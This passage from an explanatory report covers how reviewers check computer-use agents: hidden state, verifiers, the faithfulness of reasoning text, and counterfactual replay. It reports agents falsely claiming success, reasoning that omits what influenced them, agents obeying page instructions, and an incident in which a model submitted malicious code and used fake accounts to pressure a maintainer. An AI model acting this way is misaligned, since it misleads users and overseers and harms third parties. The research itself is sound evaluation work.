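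NightWatch can't help when the screen changes faster than the agent reasons. Both NightWatch and the ordinary loop failed 21 of the 49 web tasks in every run. On those tasks, the agent reasoned for about nine seconds per step, and the message or game position it needed often didn't stay on the screen that long.

NightWatch offers a dense stream of frames and a timestamp for each event, which would let a reviewer tell whether a change came before or after a click. Its frames after an action show the screen once it has settled, so a successful click is less likely to look like a failure. But its interventions can leave gaps in the log. When it interrupts the agent, it removes the cancelled reasoning from the agent's history and supplies the new screenshot as if it were an ordinary one. On OSWorld, it does the same with a discarded click. Unless the harness logs these interventions separately,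 the reviewer will see a long delay between two screenshots and no trace of the click the model chose in between.

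## What can be true of the computer but absent from the screen?

Even a continuous recording of the bookshop run would show only what the browser displayed. The account page might show the new address while the system that prints the parcel labels still has the old one. Agents that work on a user's machine also change files and settings that no open window displays. Facts that matter to the task but don't appear in the captured images are hidden state.

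| What the agent did | What a screenshot could show | What it couldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a document without saving it | the new text, and perhaps an "unsaved" mark in the title bar | that the file still contains the old text |
| Saved a file in another folder | the folder's name, if the harness captured the save dialog | the file's contents on the disk, or an old copy where the user will look |
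| Changed a setting in a window that it then closed | the position of the switch while the window was open | whether the setting is on now |
| Sent a message from a program in the background | the message in the "Sent" list, if someone opens it | whether the server delivered it |
| Ran a script in a terminal | the command and its printed output, if the terminal was visible | files that the script changed without printing anything |

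### When the screen and the computer disagree

When a document is unsaved, the screenshot taken after the agent's action contains exactly the text the user asked for, so the run looks finished. A screenshot may still show that the save is incomplete. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUI-HARVEST* that an agent can claim success after clicking Save while a dialog is still open, and that dialog would be visible in the last screenshot.

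The stored data can also be right while the screen is out of date. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn their agent in *Hybrid Computer Use* that an application with a document open shows its own copy. If a script edits the file while it is open, the application's next save overwrites the script's changes. A running program can overwrite an edited settings file in the same way. Web pages can be out of date too. *EnvOS* (2026) describes a case in which every page served after a change still showed the old limit, although the database held the new one.

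A closed menu can hide a setting. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to turn on Do Not Disturb in Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. The agent opened the notification menu and tried to click the switch, which was off. The menu closed, and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported success, but the setting was still off. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a phone, where the task is to take two photos. Even human judges can't tell from the screenshots whether the agent took both, but opening the photo gallery shows whether it did.

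Work done through a terminal may leave no visible trace. Wang and colleagues built an agent that can use code, the accessibility tree and the screen. On OSWorld, it scored 65.6% with all three and 66.1% without screenshots or mouse control, a difference within the normal variation between runs. A visual log of such a run could show the same desktop from start to finish.

The damage can also be out of view. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, and 42% of the reports describe harm outside the project the agent was working on. One agent corrupted a settings file while installing software, then deleted the file. A screenshot of the project window wouldn't show such harm, though a collection of reports can't establish how common it is.

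### How VeriCUA checks a finished run

VeriCUA, the verifier from Sun and colleagues that distinguishes attested from asserted evidence, starts work once the agent has stopped. It can use three views of the task:

- The recorded run, or trajectory.
- The current screen, which the verifier captures afresh as an image or as a text description of the controls.
- Stored data, such as files, application databases and saved settings.

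The verifier first finds out which applications are installed on the machine and where they keep their data. It then writes its list of requirements and uses the result of each check to choose what to inspect next.

When the verifier has access to the machine, it marks a requirement as met after one confirming read of stored data, and observations of the current screen can support that finding. It marks the requirement as unmet if two checks contradict it, and otherwise leaves it as unknown. The run succeeds if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. If some are unknown and none is unmet, the verifier gives no verdict.

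In one test, the user asked for a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported that it had finished. VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media database. It could tell new clips from old ones by comparing the phone's storage with a record the harness made before the run.

### False positives and abstentions

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a model that judged each run from the request and the final screenshot. Both used Gemini 3 Flash. The correct verdicts came from the scripts of AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, and ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific software.

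| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, screenshot judge | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| False positive rate, VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| Successful runs accepted, screenshot judge | 69.7% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Successful runs accepted, VeriCUA | 87.9% | 71.3% | 60.0% |
| Runs on which VeriCUA gave a verdict | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| Accuracy of those verdicts | 95.1% | 88.7% | 91.6% |

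The AndroidWorld result is based on few runs. Sun and colleagues also report VeriCUA's false positives on AndroidWorld as 3 of 41 failed runs, which is 7.3% rather than 7.7%, and the judge's other scores imply that it accepted about six failed runs. VeriCUA's false-positive rate on OSWorld is probably too high, because the official script had wrongly marked about 18 of the 28 runs counted as false positives as failures. The same script errors may also have raised the judge's rate.

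A verifier with access to the machine can still be wrong. A third verifier, which used one model-written checking script per task, had false positive rates of 16.9%, 25.9% and 21.7%. The model wrote each script without first inspecting the application, so a script could check the wrong place for the data.

The false positive rates also depend on the researchers' decision to count each abstention as a verdict of failure, which means an abstention can never be a false positive. A verifier that abstained on every run would have a false positive rate of zero without ever identifying a successful run.

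The published rates imply that VeriCUA abstained on about 79 of the 361 OSWorld runs, including about 37 failures and 42 successes. It accepted about 17% of the failed runs it decided, compared with the reported 13.9% of all failed runs. The 17% is still well below the judge's 27.9%, although the judge also had to decide the runs on which VeriCUA abstained. Abstaining on the 42 successes explains why VeriCUA accepted a smaller share of successful OSWorld runs than the judge did.

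Anyone measuring an agent's success rate should report abstentions separately, because counting them as failures makes the rate too low. For a user waiting to hear whether an order went through, an abstention is a reason to check it.

VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of false completion reports, in which the agent reported finishing a task that the official script marked as failed. It did better than the screenshot judge and the generated scripts on all three benchmarks.

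### Reading files or opening the right window

To find out how much the stored data contributed, the researchers ran VeriCUA on AndroidWorld with and without it:

| Checks available | Runs decided | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 45% | 57.6% | 3 of 41 |
| Screen, files and databases | 82% | 87.9% | 3 of 41 |

Each additional correct verdict relied on reading a file or an application's data. In one case, the playback database showed that the agent had queued items in the requested order, but the screenshot judge and the generated script both marked the run as failed. Without stored data, VeriCUA left many more runs undecided, which is appropriate when the evidence is missing, and didn't accept more failed runs.

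The screen-only version was seriously limited, though, because VeriCUA can capture the current screen but can't click to open a menu or go to another page. VAGEN, the verifier from Cui and colleagues, can also operate the computer. It first checks the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these don't settle the question, it opens earlier screenshots, and if those don't help, it runs commands or uses the mouse and keyboard. In the Do Not Disturb example, it opened the notification menu, saw that the switch was still off, and ran commands to confirm this.

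Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on OSWorld runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two annotators rechecked the runs that the official scripts had failed. These are the results against the corrected verdicts:

| What the verifier could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 73.8% |
| Screenshots from the last 15 steps, and all actions | 84.7% |
| VAGEN: the recorded run and the live machine | 92.9% |

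More than half of the improvement over using only the final screenshot came from using more of the recording. Sun and colleagues' comparison was with a judge that saw one image, so it probably overstates how much access to the machine adds to a good visual log.

Another test removed some of VAGEN's tools and measured accuracy against the uncorrected scripts. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.5% when VAGEN had no way to interact with the machine, to 79.4% when it lost only the mouse and keyboard, and to 82.0% when it lost only commands and code. Opening the right window therefore mattered more to VAGEN than running commands, whereas VeriCUA depended on stored data because it couldn't open anything.

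A verifier that can click can change the evidence. Opening an unread email marks it as read, and a careless click could submit a form. Cui and colleagues recommend running such verifiers in an isolated environment with limited permissions, and restricting them to reading where possible. VeriCUA allows only a fixed set of read commands and compares the inspected data from before and after the check.

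Both methods need access that an ordinary reviewer may lack. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA had full administrator rights to a simulated phone and could read every data store that the official script could. The bookshop customer can't query the shop's database. The most practical check is to reload the page and look at the record again, as Wang and colleagues recommend to their agent for web changes. This would reveal that the shop hadn't saved an address shown on the page, but it wouldn't reveal a problem in the system that prints the labels.

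### When only the recording is left

The machine may have changed or no longer exist by the time someone reviews a run. In that case, VeriCUA searches the saved frames, the action log and any recorded accessibility trees. It makes up to three passes, each looking first for support and then for contradictions. If requirements are still unresolved, it uses its initial verdict, which it based on the last five frames.

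This happened on 23% of 715 WebArena runs. The fallback gives a verdict of success or failure, but whether the requirements were met remains unknown. A reviewer who receives only the final verdict can't tell it from one based on evidence, so the record should show whether the verdict came from evidence or from the fallback.

VeriCUA's advantage is also smaller on recordings. Its accuracy on WebArena was 82.7%, compared with 81.3% for the best of the other judges. In a separate comparison of inputs, VeriCUA resolved 33% of WebArena runs from screenshots alone and 75% when it also had accessibility trees. Its overall accuracy was 80.0% both times, so the trees mainly gave its verdicts better support. With trees alone, it resolved 85% of runs, but its accuracy fell to 76.7%.

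A recorded tree can show a mistake that isn't visible in the last image. In one shopping task, the final screen showed cheap shoes and looked right. The tree listed prices above the user's limit and showed that the agent was on a keyword search page instead of the category page.

### What files and databases miss

Checking stored data can also miss errors that are visible on the screen. In another recorded run, an agent had to add centred text to a video. All the other judges accepted the run because the agent had exported the finished video, but VeriCUA looked at a frame of the preview and found the text at the top. A check that the exported file existed and had the right name would also have passed the run. A program could extract a frame from the file, but someone or something would still have to look at the frame.

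Sun and colleagues' results on AndroidWorld support the same conclusion. Their default checks there used code and text descriptions of the screen. Adding one pass over screenshots and image files raised agreement with the official verdicts to 87% and helped more than adding another default pass.

The best evidence also varies between applications. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 mini judge office tasks, first from the recorded run alone and then with access to a machine restored to its final state. Access to the machine raised the judge's F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a judge accepts failures or rejects successes, from 45 to 76 for PowerPoint, from 48 to 72 for Word and from 64 to 82 for Excel, though each set had only 24 to 42 runs. When the judge could inspect the machine, screenshots alone worked best for Word, while Excel needed both screenshots and accessibility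 trees.

The final state of a computer also shows little about how the agent got there. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives a personal-finance example in which the agent's saved report put Amazon purchases at $1,147, although the account data it had retrieved showed $1,832.48. The report looks plausible on its own, and a reviewer can find the error only by checking the record of the run.

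Sanayei and colleagues tested verifiers on 100 personal-assistant runs. On requirements about how the agent did the task, a verifier given both the final state and a log of the agent's tool calls and results had an F1 score of 97 out of 100. The best verifier given only the final state scored 90. These agents used text-based tools, but a visual log serves the same purpose when an agent reads a number from the screen.

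Finally, a check for the requested result can miss changes that nobody requested. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges that its own scripts would pass an agent that created the right record but also altered another. An audit found that the terminal agent had changed data on 9 of 465 tasks that required only information. In the bookshop example, a database query for "14 Mill Lane" would succeed even if the agent had also replaced the billing address. A screenshot of the account page might show both addresses, but a reviewer needs a copy of the data from before the run to find a change that never appeared on the screen.

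## Do screenshots and written reasoning explain why an agent chose an action?

Suppose a user asks an agent for a museum's opening hours. The museum's website shows a cookie notice with two buttons, "Accept all" and "Necessary only". The agent clicks "Accept all" and then reports the correct hours. The user would have refused the tracking cookies, so they open the log to find out why the agent accepted them.

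At least four explanations fit:

- The notice was in the way, and the agent picked a button that would remove it.
- The agent misread the button, for instance as "Accept selection".
- The page contains the line "Please accept all cookies to use this site", and the agent obeyed it.
- The agent repeated a habit from training, because the people whose clicks it learned from nearly always chose "Accept all".

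In all four cases, the screenshot before the click shows the same notice, the click lands on the same spot, and the screenshot after it shows the same page. The page displays the line asking visitors to accept cookies whether or not the model acts on it. A continuous recording wouldn't help tell the cases apart because it would contain the same pixels, and the browser's stored data would only confirm that the site had set its cookies.

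The explanations do predict different behaviour later, and they call for different remedies:

| Explanation | Where it would probably happen again | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The notice was in the way | wherever something covers the page, even if the choice matters | tell the agent what the user prefers |
| The agent misread the button | on small or unusual buttons | a larger image, or zoom |
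| The agent obeyed the page | wherever a page gives instructions, including a hostile page | protection against prompt injection |
| The agent repeated a habit | on notices like those in its training data, perhaps even against instructions | different training |

More than one can be true at once. A model with a habit of accepting may also be following the page's request.

### Visible, perceived and decisive information

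Asking why the agent clicked means asking whether the line on the museum's page was visible in the image, whether the model read it, and whether the model would have clicked something else without it.

A screenshot directly shows only whether an instruction on the page was visible, and only if it is the image the model received, since the harness may have shrunk or removed the screenshot. Screenshots can still rule out some explanations. If the instruction was below the edge of every screenshot, and the model had no other access to the page's text, the agent can't have obeyed it.

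A model can miss information that is visible in an image. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) studies models that compare pairs of images. One model called two pictures "the same" although some furniture had changed places. Maps of its attention showed no focus on the change, and the researchers conclude that the model never perceived it. In another case, the maps highlighted the food that differed between the pictures, but the model's text called the pictures identical. The researchers regard this as proof that the model saw the difference and ignored it. That conclusion is too strong, because attention shows which parts of an image the model weighed, not how it interpreted them. Still, the attention maps differed between the two cases, while a reviewer would read much the same answer in both.

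An agent can also go ahead with a harmful action when the fact that should stop it is on the screen. *SEAM* (2026) describes tests of agents in a web browser, where a fact about a person made it harmful to go ahead with a booking. In one version, the booking form showed this fact, so it was on the screen when the agent confirmed. The agents still acted harmfully in 39% to 63% of cases. A reviewer who found the fact in the before frame could not tell from the image whether the agent had ignored it or overlooked it.

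An agent may choose an action because of something that isn't on the screen. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, describe phone agents that carry on as usual when something covers the part of the screen they need. The researchers attribute this to memorised shortcuts. If they are right, the explanation for such an action is in the training data, which screenshots of the run don't show.

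### What reasoning text adds to the images

Written reasoning seems to provide the explanation that screenshots lack. If the museum agent had written "I'll dismiss this banner to see the opening hours" before it clicked, most reviewers would conclude that the notice was simply in the way.

Researchers also rely on agents' written reasoning. Choi and colleagues needed it to tell missed clicks from misread screens, so their labels are wrong wherever the reasoning named a target that the model wasn't trying to click.

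A reviewer may not have the agent's full reasoning, since the newest Claude models provide at most a summary, and only on request. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, a different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the original. The reply also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the harness sends back on the next turn, so a log can contain this reasoning in a form its owner can't read. Claude may refuse a request to write out its internal reasoning in the ordinary reply.

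Anthropic says the summary of the agent's reasoning preserves the key ideas, but it could still omit a short detail that explains the action. If the agent's reasoning about the cookie notice included "the page says I have to accept", the summary might contain only "dismissed the cookie notice".

Harnesses also differ in how much earlier reasoning they send back to the model. Anthropic requires developers to send the encrypted reasoning back during a run. In *SEAM*'s harness, the model received its earlier visible replies but none of its earlier thinking. A reviewer who reads the reasoning from such a run in order sees earlier thinking that the model could not see when it chose its later actions.

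Reasoning text is better evidence of what the model read on the screen than of why it chose an action. A model that writes "the page asks visitors to accept all cookies" has almost certainly read that line, because the wording is specific. "There is an Accept all button" is weaker evidence, because nearly every cookie notice has one and the model could have guessed. *SPD-Faith Bench* gives an example of a model that invented a colour for a bus, apparently by following common phrasing. If the reasoning doesn't mention the line, the model may have missed it or read it without saying so.

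### Influences that the text leaves out

Faithfulness is how well written reasoning reflects what produced the action. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they often add something that may influence the model and check whether its reasoning mentions it. The first such experiments used text alone, with hints such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured answer D. Such hints can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

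Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, did this with images. In their main test, a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had to name the colour of a shape, choosing from a list of options. The researchers then added marks to the picture that endorsed a wrong option, and in a second version they also added a misleading sentence. The shape and its colour stayed the same. They counted only the 50 pictures that the model had answered correctly without any hints:

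| | Marks only | Marks and sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the endorsed wrong answer | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Chose it and mentioned no hint | 40 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

With the marks alone, the model usually followed the hint but explained its answer as if it had only looked at the shape. Adding the sentence made the explanations more open and the answers worse. Even then, 35 of the 49 explanations for wrong answers mentioned only the sentence. A reviewer reading them would conclude that the sentence had misled the model and would probably not suspect the marks, although the marks alone had been enough to mislead it in 44 cases.

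Asking the model to describe its evidence and acknowledge any hints didn't solve the problem. On 40 of the pictures, the number of wrong answers that didn't mention the hint fell from 6 to 0, but the model still chose the endorsed wrong answer 39 times. On 65 recoloured photographs, the share of wrong answers rose from 83.1% to 95.4% with the same request.

Commercial models varied widely in smaller runs. On questions about artistic style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna followed the hints in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them in 19 of 21 and did not mention them in 4. On the coloured shapes, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed 20 of 42 and mentioned a hint every time. These runs are too small to rank the models, but they show that no single rule about when models mention an influence holds for all of them.

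A different test removes something instead of adding it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers erased one object from each of several thousand photographs and asked eight open models the same question about the original and the edited version. They measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved:

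shift = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + ...)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the answers for the original photograph, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the probabilities for the edited one. The shift is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the model moves entirely to other answers. Faithful reasoning should mention an object more often when erasing it causes a large shift. The researchers therefore calculated the correlation between the shift and whether the text mentioned the object, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

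| When the model wrote its explanation | Everyday-knowledge questions | Does a statement fit the photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| Before answering | 0.200 | 0.129 |
| After answering | 0.303 | 0.264 |

All of these correlations are weak. Explanations written after the answer did better, which is surprising because people tend to trust reasoning more when it comes first. The same models looked excellent on a simpler score, which counted an explanation as a failure only if erasing an object changed the model's top answer and the text didn't mention that object. Erasing one object rarely changed the top answer, so the reasoning written before answering scored 0.930 and 0.895. A high faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows what counted as a failure.

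These models answered multiple-choice questions rather than operating a computer, and most were much smaller than the models in commercial agents. Still, the museum's page resembles the test with the marks and the sentence, because websites use colour and size as well as text to promote one button. If an agent's reasoning mentions only the text, the bright green of the "Accept all" button may still have influenced its choice.

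### When an agent states one action and takes another

A more basic question is whether an agent's action matches its written reasoning at all. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested six phone agents on three collections of recorded tasks. At each step, they compared the agent's action with a reference action. They also had another model work out which action the agent's reasoning implied, and compared that with the reference.

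If the museum's visitor had asked for necessary cookies only, the four possible results would be:

| Reasoning points to | Agent clicks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Necessary only" | "Necessary only" | both right |
| "Necessary only" | "Accept all" | execution gap |
| "Accept all" | "Necessary only" | reasoning gap |
| "Accept all" | "Accept all" | both wrong |

The reasoning was right more often than the action in 14 of the 18 pairings of model and collection. In those 14, execution gaps (right reasoning, wrong action) therefore outnumbered reasoning gaps (wrong reasoning, right action). Larger models had fewer gaps, but a model with 72 billion parameters still had execution gaps on more than 10% of steps.

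The method may make the reasoning look better than it is, because the model that interpreted the reasoning also received the screenshot and could sometimes have found the right action there when the text was vague. The researchers checked the model's verdicts against human annotators on a sample of 1,800 steps and found them accurate overall, but they kept only the steps on which two annotators agreed, which were probably the clearer ones.

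Reasoning gaps are more troubling than execution gaps for a reviewer who wants to know why an agent acted. An execution gap is a visible error between the plan and the click. When there is a reasoning gap, the agent clicks correctly and the run looks fine, even though the written reasoning points to a different action. Dong and colleagues found many reasoning gaps in agents that had learned from recorded examples, and they think these agents had learned shortcuts to the right action that bypassed the reasoning.

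In *PACT*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) selected 23 steps on which a phone agent had stated a correct plan, such as tapping a visible plus button, but then issued a command to open an app instead. They gave the agent the same screenshot, instruction and reasoning again and had it produce only the action. It chose the right action in 13 cases and the wrong one in 10, so a correct written plan wasn't enough to produce the correct action.

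The researchers chose these steps because the agent had failed on them, so 10 in 23 isn't the usual failure rate. In a much larger collection, a program compared the stated plan with the action, and the two matched on 83.71% of the steps it could check. On about one in six of those steps, a reviewer who believed the text would have been wrong about the action, let alone the reason for it.

### Reasoning written after the fact for training

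Part of the explanation may be how agents learn to write their reasoning. Most training data consists of recordings of people clicking through websites and apps. These recordings usually include only short reasons for the actions, or none, so developers have a language model write the reasons afterwards.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *GUI-Libra* how a model writes reasoning for actions that a person has already taken. An earlier project, AGUVIS, gave GPT-4o the user's instruction, the previous actions and the person's next action, and asked for a brief thought to go with it. For GUI-Libra, the writing model has to describe the screen, reflect on progress and plan, which gives an average of 210 tokens of reasoning per step, compared with 85 or fewer in the AGUVIS data. The model is still given the recorded action, but it may choose a different one if it can justify the change.

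The researchers then filter the steps by having another model predict each action ten times and discarding any step where fewer than three predictions match the recorded action. A further model checks that the recorded click falls on the control that the reasoning describes. About 81,000 of 170,000 steps remain. These checks remove many mismatches between text and click, but they can't establish that the text gives the person's reason for clicking, because nobody recorded that reason and the person may not have had one.

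Suppose a recording shows someone clicking "Accept all" on a cookie notice out of impatience. The writing model might explain the click as "The notice blocks the content, so I'll accept to continue." An agent trained on thousands of such steps can learn both the click and the sentence. If it later accepts the museum's cookies out of habit, it will still write that the notice was in the way. Its written reasoning would then point to one of the four explanations because of its training rather than anything that happened in this run.

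The trained agent's reasoning may still influence what it does, wherever the style of that reasoning came from, because the agent writes it before acting. But Yang and colleagues also train on copies of the same steps with the reasoning removed, so the agent can act with or without it, which makes it harder to assume that the reasoning was necessary for any particular click. Developers also have a reason to keep the reasoning short, because clicks became less accurate in the researchers' tests as the text got longer.

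Later training can add to the problem. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training favours those with the highest scores. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, studied models that insert visual details into their reasoning and found that these details were often unfaithful. They blame a scoring rule that rewarded the model for including visual details in the right format but did not check whether the details were correct.

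### Training agents to mean what they write

Several groups have tried to train more faithful agents. Hu and colleagues call a step faithful when the evidence on the screen and the user's instruction support the response, and the action follows from the reasoning. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the agent should go back or stop rather than guess.

Their phone agent first learns from examples of going back and stopping. It then goes through reinforcement learning with a reward for each attempt at a step:

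reward = λ × (match with the reference action) + (1 − λ) × (match between reasoning and action)

Both matches range from 0 to 1, and λ sets the balance between them. Vague reasoning gets a neutral score. This kind of training works by comparing several attempts at the same step, so when all of them receive the same reward, there is no difference to learn from. This is common when the only right move is to press "back". The researchers therefore add two imaginary attempts, with rewards of 0 and 1, to every group, so that identical failures still count as bad and identical successes as good.

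The success rate on the "trap" cases, which test whether the agent holds back when it should, rose from 13.88% to 80.21%. This is behavioural evidence about why the agent acts. If an agent stops when something covers the button it needs, its choice probably depended on seeing the button. The reward for matching text and action is weaker evidence. Cai and colleagues point out that a model can raise such a score by changing its plan to justify a wrong action, and that it can follow a bad plan with perfect consistency.

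Their own method, PACT, uses the reference action to find replies in which the plan was right but the click was wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowers the score of the whole reply in such cases, so it also discourages the correct plan. PACT exempts the words of the plan from the penalty and teaches the model to prefer the reference action after the same reasoning. It does not reward agreement between plan and action as such. On the 23 selected steps, the trained agent always acted correctly when given the original plan. In the larger collection, agreement between plan and action rose from 83.71% to 89.74%, and the share of AndroidWorld tasks completed rose from 60.34% to 68.97%.

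A simpler version trained the model on the reference action whenever it had chosen a wrong one, without checking the plan. It completed 61.21% of AndroidWorld tasks, slightly more than the original agent, but agreement between plan and action fell to 80.04%. On steps that came with an explicit instruction, agreement fell from 86.39% to 78.47%. So an agent can complete slightly more tasks while its reasoning becomes a worse guide to its actions, and users who see only the success rate wouldn't notice.

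Even after PACT, about one step in ten shows a mismatch between the agent's written reasoning and its action. When the two do match, the reasoning doesn't necessarily explain the action. For example, an agent can write "I'll accept the cookies" and then accept them without telling the user why it chose to.

### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

Supporters of monitoring think reasoning text is worth reading if it reveals enough problems that the actions alone would hide, even if it isn't a complete or faithful account. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which argues for this approach, reports that misbehaving models often state what they are doing. For example, one model writes, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Screenshots couldn't show whether the website or the user had prompted that transfer. If the museum agent had written a similar sentence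 about cookies, the reviewer would have good reason to suspect that it obeyed the page, and could then look for other pages where it did the same.

Unfaithful text can also be useful, because a reviewer can compare its description of the screen with the screenshot. If the agent writes that the notice has only one button, and the before frame shows two, the agent probably misread the screen, whatever else led to the click.

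How much the text adds in practice is less clear. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) reports tests in which language models monitored agents for harmful tasks. The monitors typically succeeded 65% to 85% of the time, which the researchers consider too unreliable for use as the only safeguard. They did better on ordinary malicious prompts than on computer use. Removing the agent's reasoning generally lowered their success only moderately, so the monitors must have got much of their information from the actions. It is unclear how far these results apply to agents that work from screenshots, where an action may be only a pair of coordinates and the text could matter more.

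More recent evidence from desktop tasks suggests that an agent's earlier steps can reveal problems its final report omits. *CURA* (2026) describes an agent that failed 71 of 361 OSWorld tasks. It ended 64 of those failed runs by claiming success, and in 61 of the 64 it mentioned no obstacle. It also had a way to report failure, which it never used in about 9,100 calls. The researchers found no sign of deliberate deception. A reviewer who read only the final reports would have missed nearly all the failures, but the records of the failed runs often contained grounds for suspicion, such as expressions of uncertainty, repeated actions and abandoned strategies.

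An agent's written reasoning is better evidence that something went wrong than that nothing did. If the agent writes that it is following a page's instructions, that is worth investigating even if the model's reasoning is often unfaithful, because an agent that wasn't following them would seldom write this. Sensible-sounding reasoning is only weak evidence that the agent acted properly, since agents learn to write it whatever caused the click.

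The argument for monitoring written reasoning is also strongest for difficult tasks. An agent planning a fraudulent transfer over many steps may need to work out the plan in writing, where a monitor can read it. Closing a cookie notice takes no such planning. Anthropic says Claude may skip thinking altogether when a request is simple, in which case the log contains the click and the two screenshots but no reasoning.

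## Which tests can show what caused an action?

A developer can test the four explanations for the museum agent's click on "Accept all" by changing the page and giving the model the same step again. The screenshots and written reasoning weren't enough to show which explanation was right.

### How counterfactual replay works

Counterfactual replay means running the same step again with one part of the input changed, to see whether the action changes. The developer first restores everything the model received at that step, including the standing instructions, the user's request, the earlier turns and the screenshots at the size the harness sent them. The developer then has the model produce its next action many times, without carrying any of them out. Repetition is necessary because models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same input can lead to different clicks. Finally,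 the developer alters one element, samples again and compares the frequencies:

effect = P(action | original input) − P(action | altered input)

Each P is the probability that the model chooses the action, which the developer estimates from the share of samples in which it does. An effect of 0 means the element made no difference, and a negative effect means it made the action less likely.

Here is an invented example. Suppose the line "Please accept all cookies to use this site" is in a banner at the top of the museum's page. With the banner present, the agent clicks "Accept all" in 18 of 20 runs. With the banner removed, it does so in 3 of 20. The effect is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. The standard error, which measures how much this estimate would vary by chance, is

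√(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.10

The range within two standard errors of the estimate is about 0.55 to 0.95. That formula is rough for 20 samples, and a method better suited to small samples gives about 0.46 to 0.87. Under either method, chance is an implausible explanation.

The result supports the narrow claim that the banner made this model much more likely to accept the cookies at this step. The model sometimes accepts without the banner, so some of the clicks it makes with the banner would have happened anyway. If the banner never stops the model from accepting when it otherwise would, about 0.75/0.90, or 83%, of the clicks made with the banner depended on it. The user could be fairly confident that the banner caused the click in the log, but not certain.

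The result doesn't show that the model obeyed the text. The banner may have pushed the cookie notice down over the opening hours, for instance. Other changes can separate the explanations:

| Change to the input | Explanation it tests | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the banner but replace its text with the café's hours | the agent obeyed the page | far fewer acceptances |
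| Move the notice away from the opening hours | the notice was in the way | the agent usually leaves the notice alone |
| Enlarge the labels on the buttons | the agent misread the button | fewer acceptances |
| Add "refuse tracking cookies" to the request | the agent has a habit that overrides instructions | the agent still often accepts |

A habit is the hardest of these to establish, because it comes from training, and a replay can't change the training.

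### How a replay can mislead

Editing a screenshot can create a screen that no real website would show. If the developer paints a white rectangle over the banner, the model may react to the odd gap. Deleting the banner from the page's code and taking a new screenshot is usually better, although the rest of the page then moves up. As a comparison, the developer can delete something unimportant of the same size. If that also lowers the number of acceptances, the editing itself is probably affecting the model.

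Another problem is that several cues can each be enough to cause the same action. Suppose the "Accept all" button is also bright green, and either the colour or the banner is enough to make the agent accept. A developer who tried only removing the banner and then only making the button grey would see almost no change either time, and would wrongly conclude that neither cue matters. This could happen with Rahimiakbar and colleagues' pictures. The marks alone misled the model almost as often as the marks and the sentence together, so removing the sentence would suggest an effect of only 0.10, however often the sentence alone would have misled the model. The number of samples needed to test every combination grows quickly with the number of cues. Six cues have 64 combinations, which require 1,280 samples at 20 each.

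The replay also has to use the same model, settings and full context as the original run. This may be impossible if the vendor has retired the model or the harness didn't save what it sent. On the newest Claude models, removing an earlier screenshot invalidates the thinking that followed it, so a replay that tests the screenshot's influence this way changes both the screenshot and the thinking.

Even the complete text and images may not be enough to show what caused an action. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which a harness abandons part of a run and goes back to an earlier point. The server running the model can keep data from the abandoned part. The leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. A developer who replayed the run from the log would miss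 this cause.

The developer must also decide whether to restore the written reasoning that came just before the click. If the input already contains "I'll accept the cookies", the model will probably accept them whatever the page looks like. Cai and colleagues restored the reasoning on their 23 steps to test whether a correct plan leads to a correct action. To test the page's influence, the developer has to have the model write new reasoning in every sample.

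### Replaying the UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, used replay to test an explanation for a real incident. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). In its reasoning, the model had described its targets as simulated. If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

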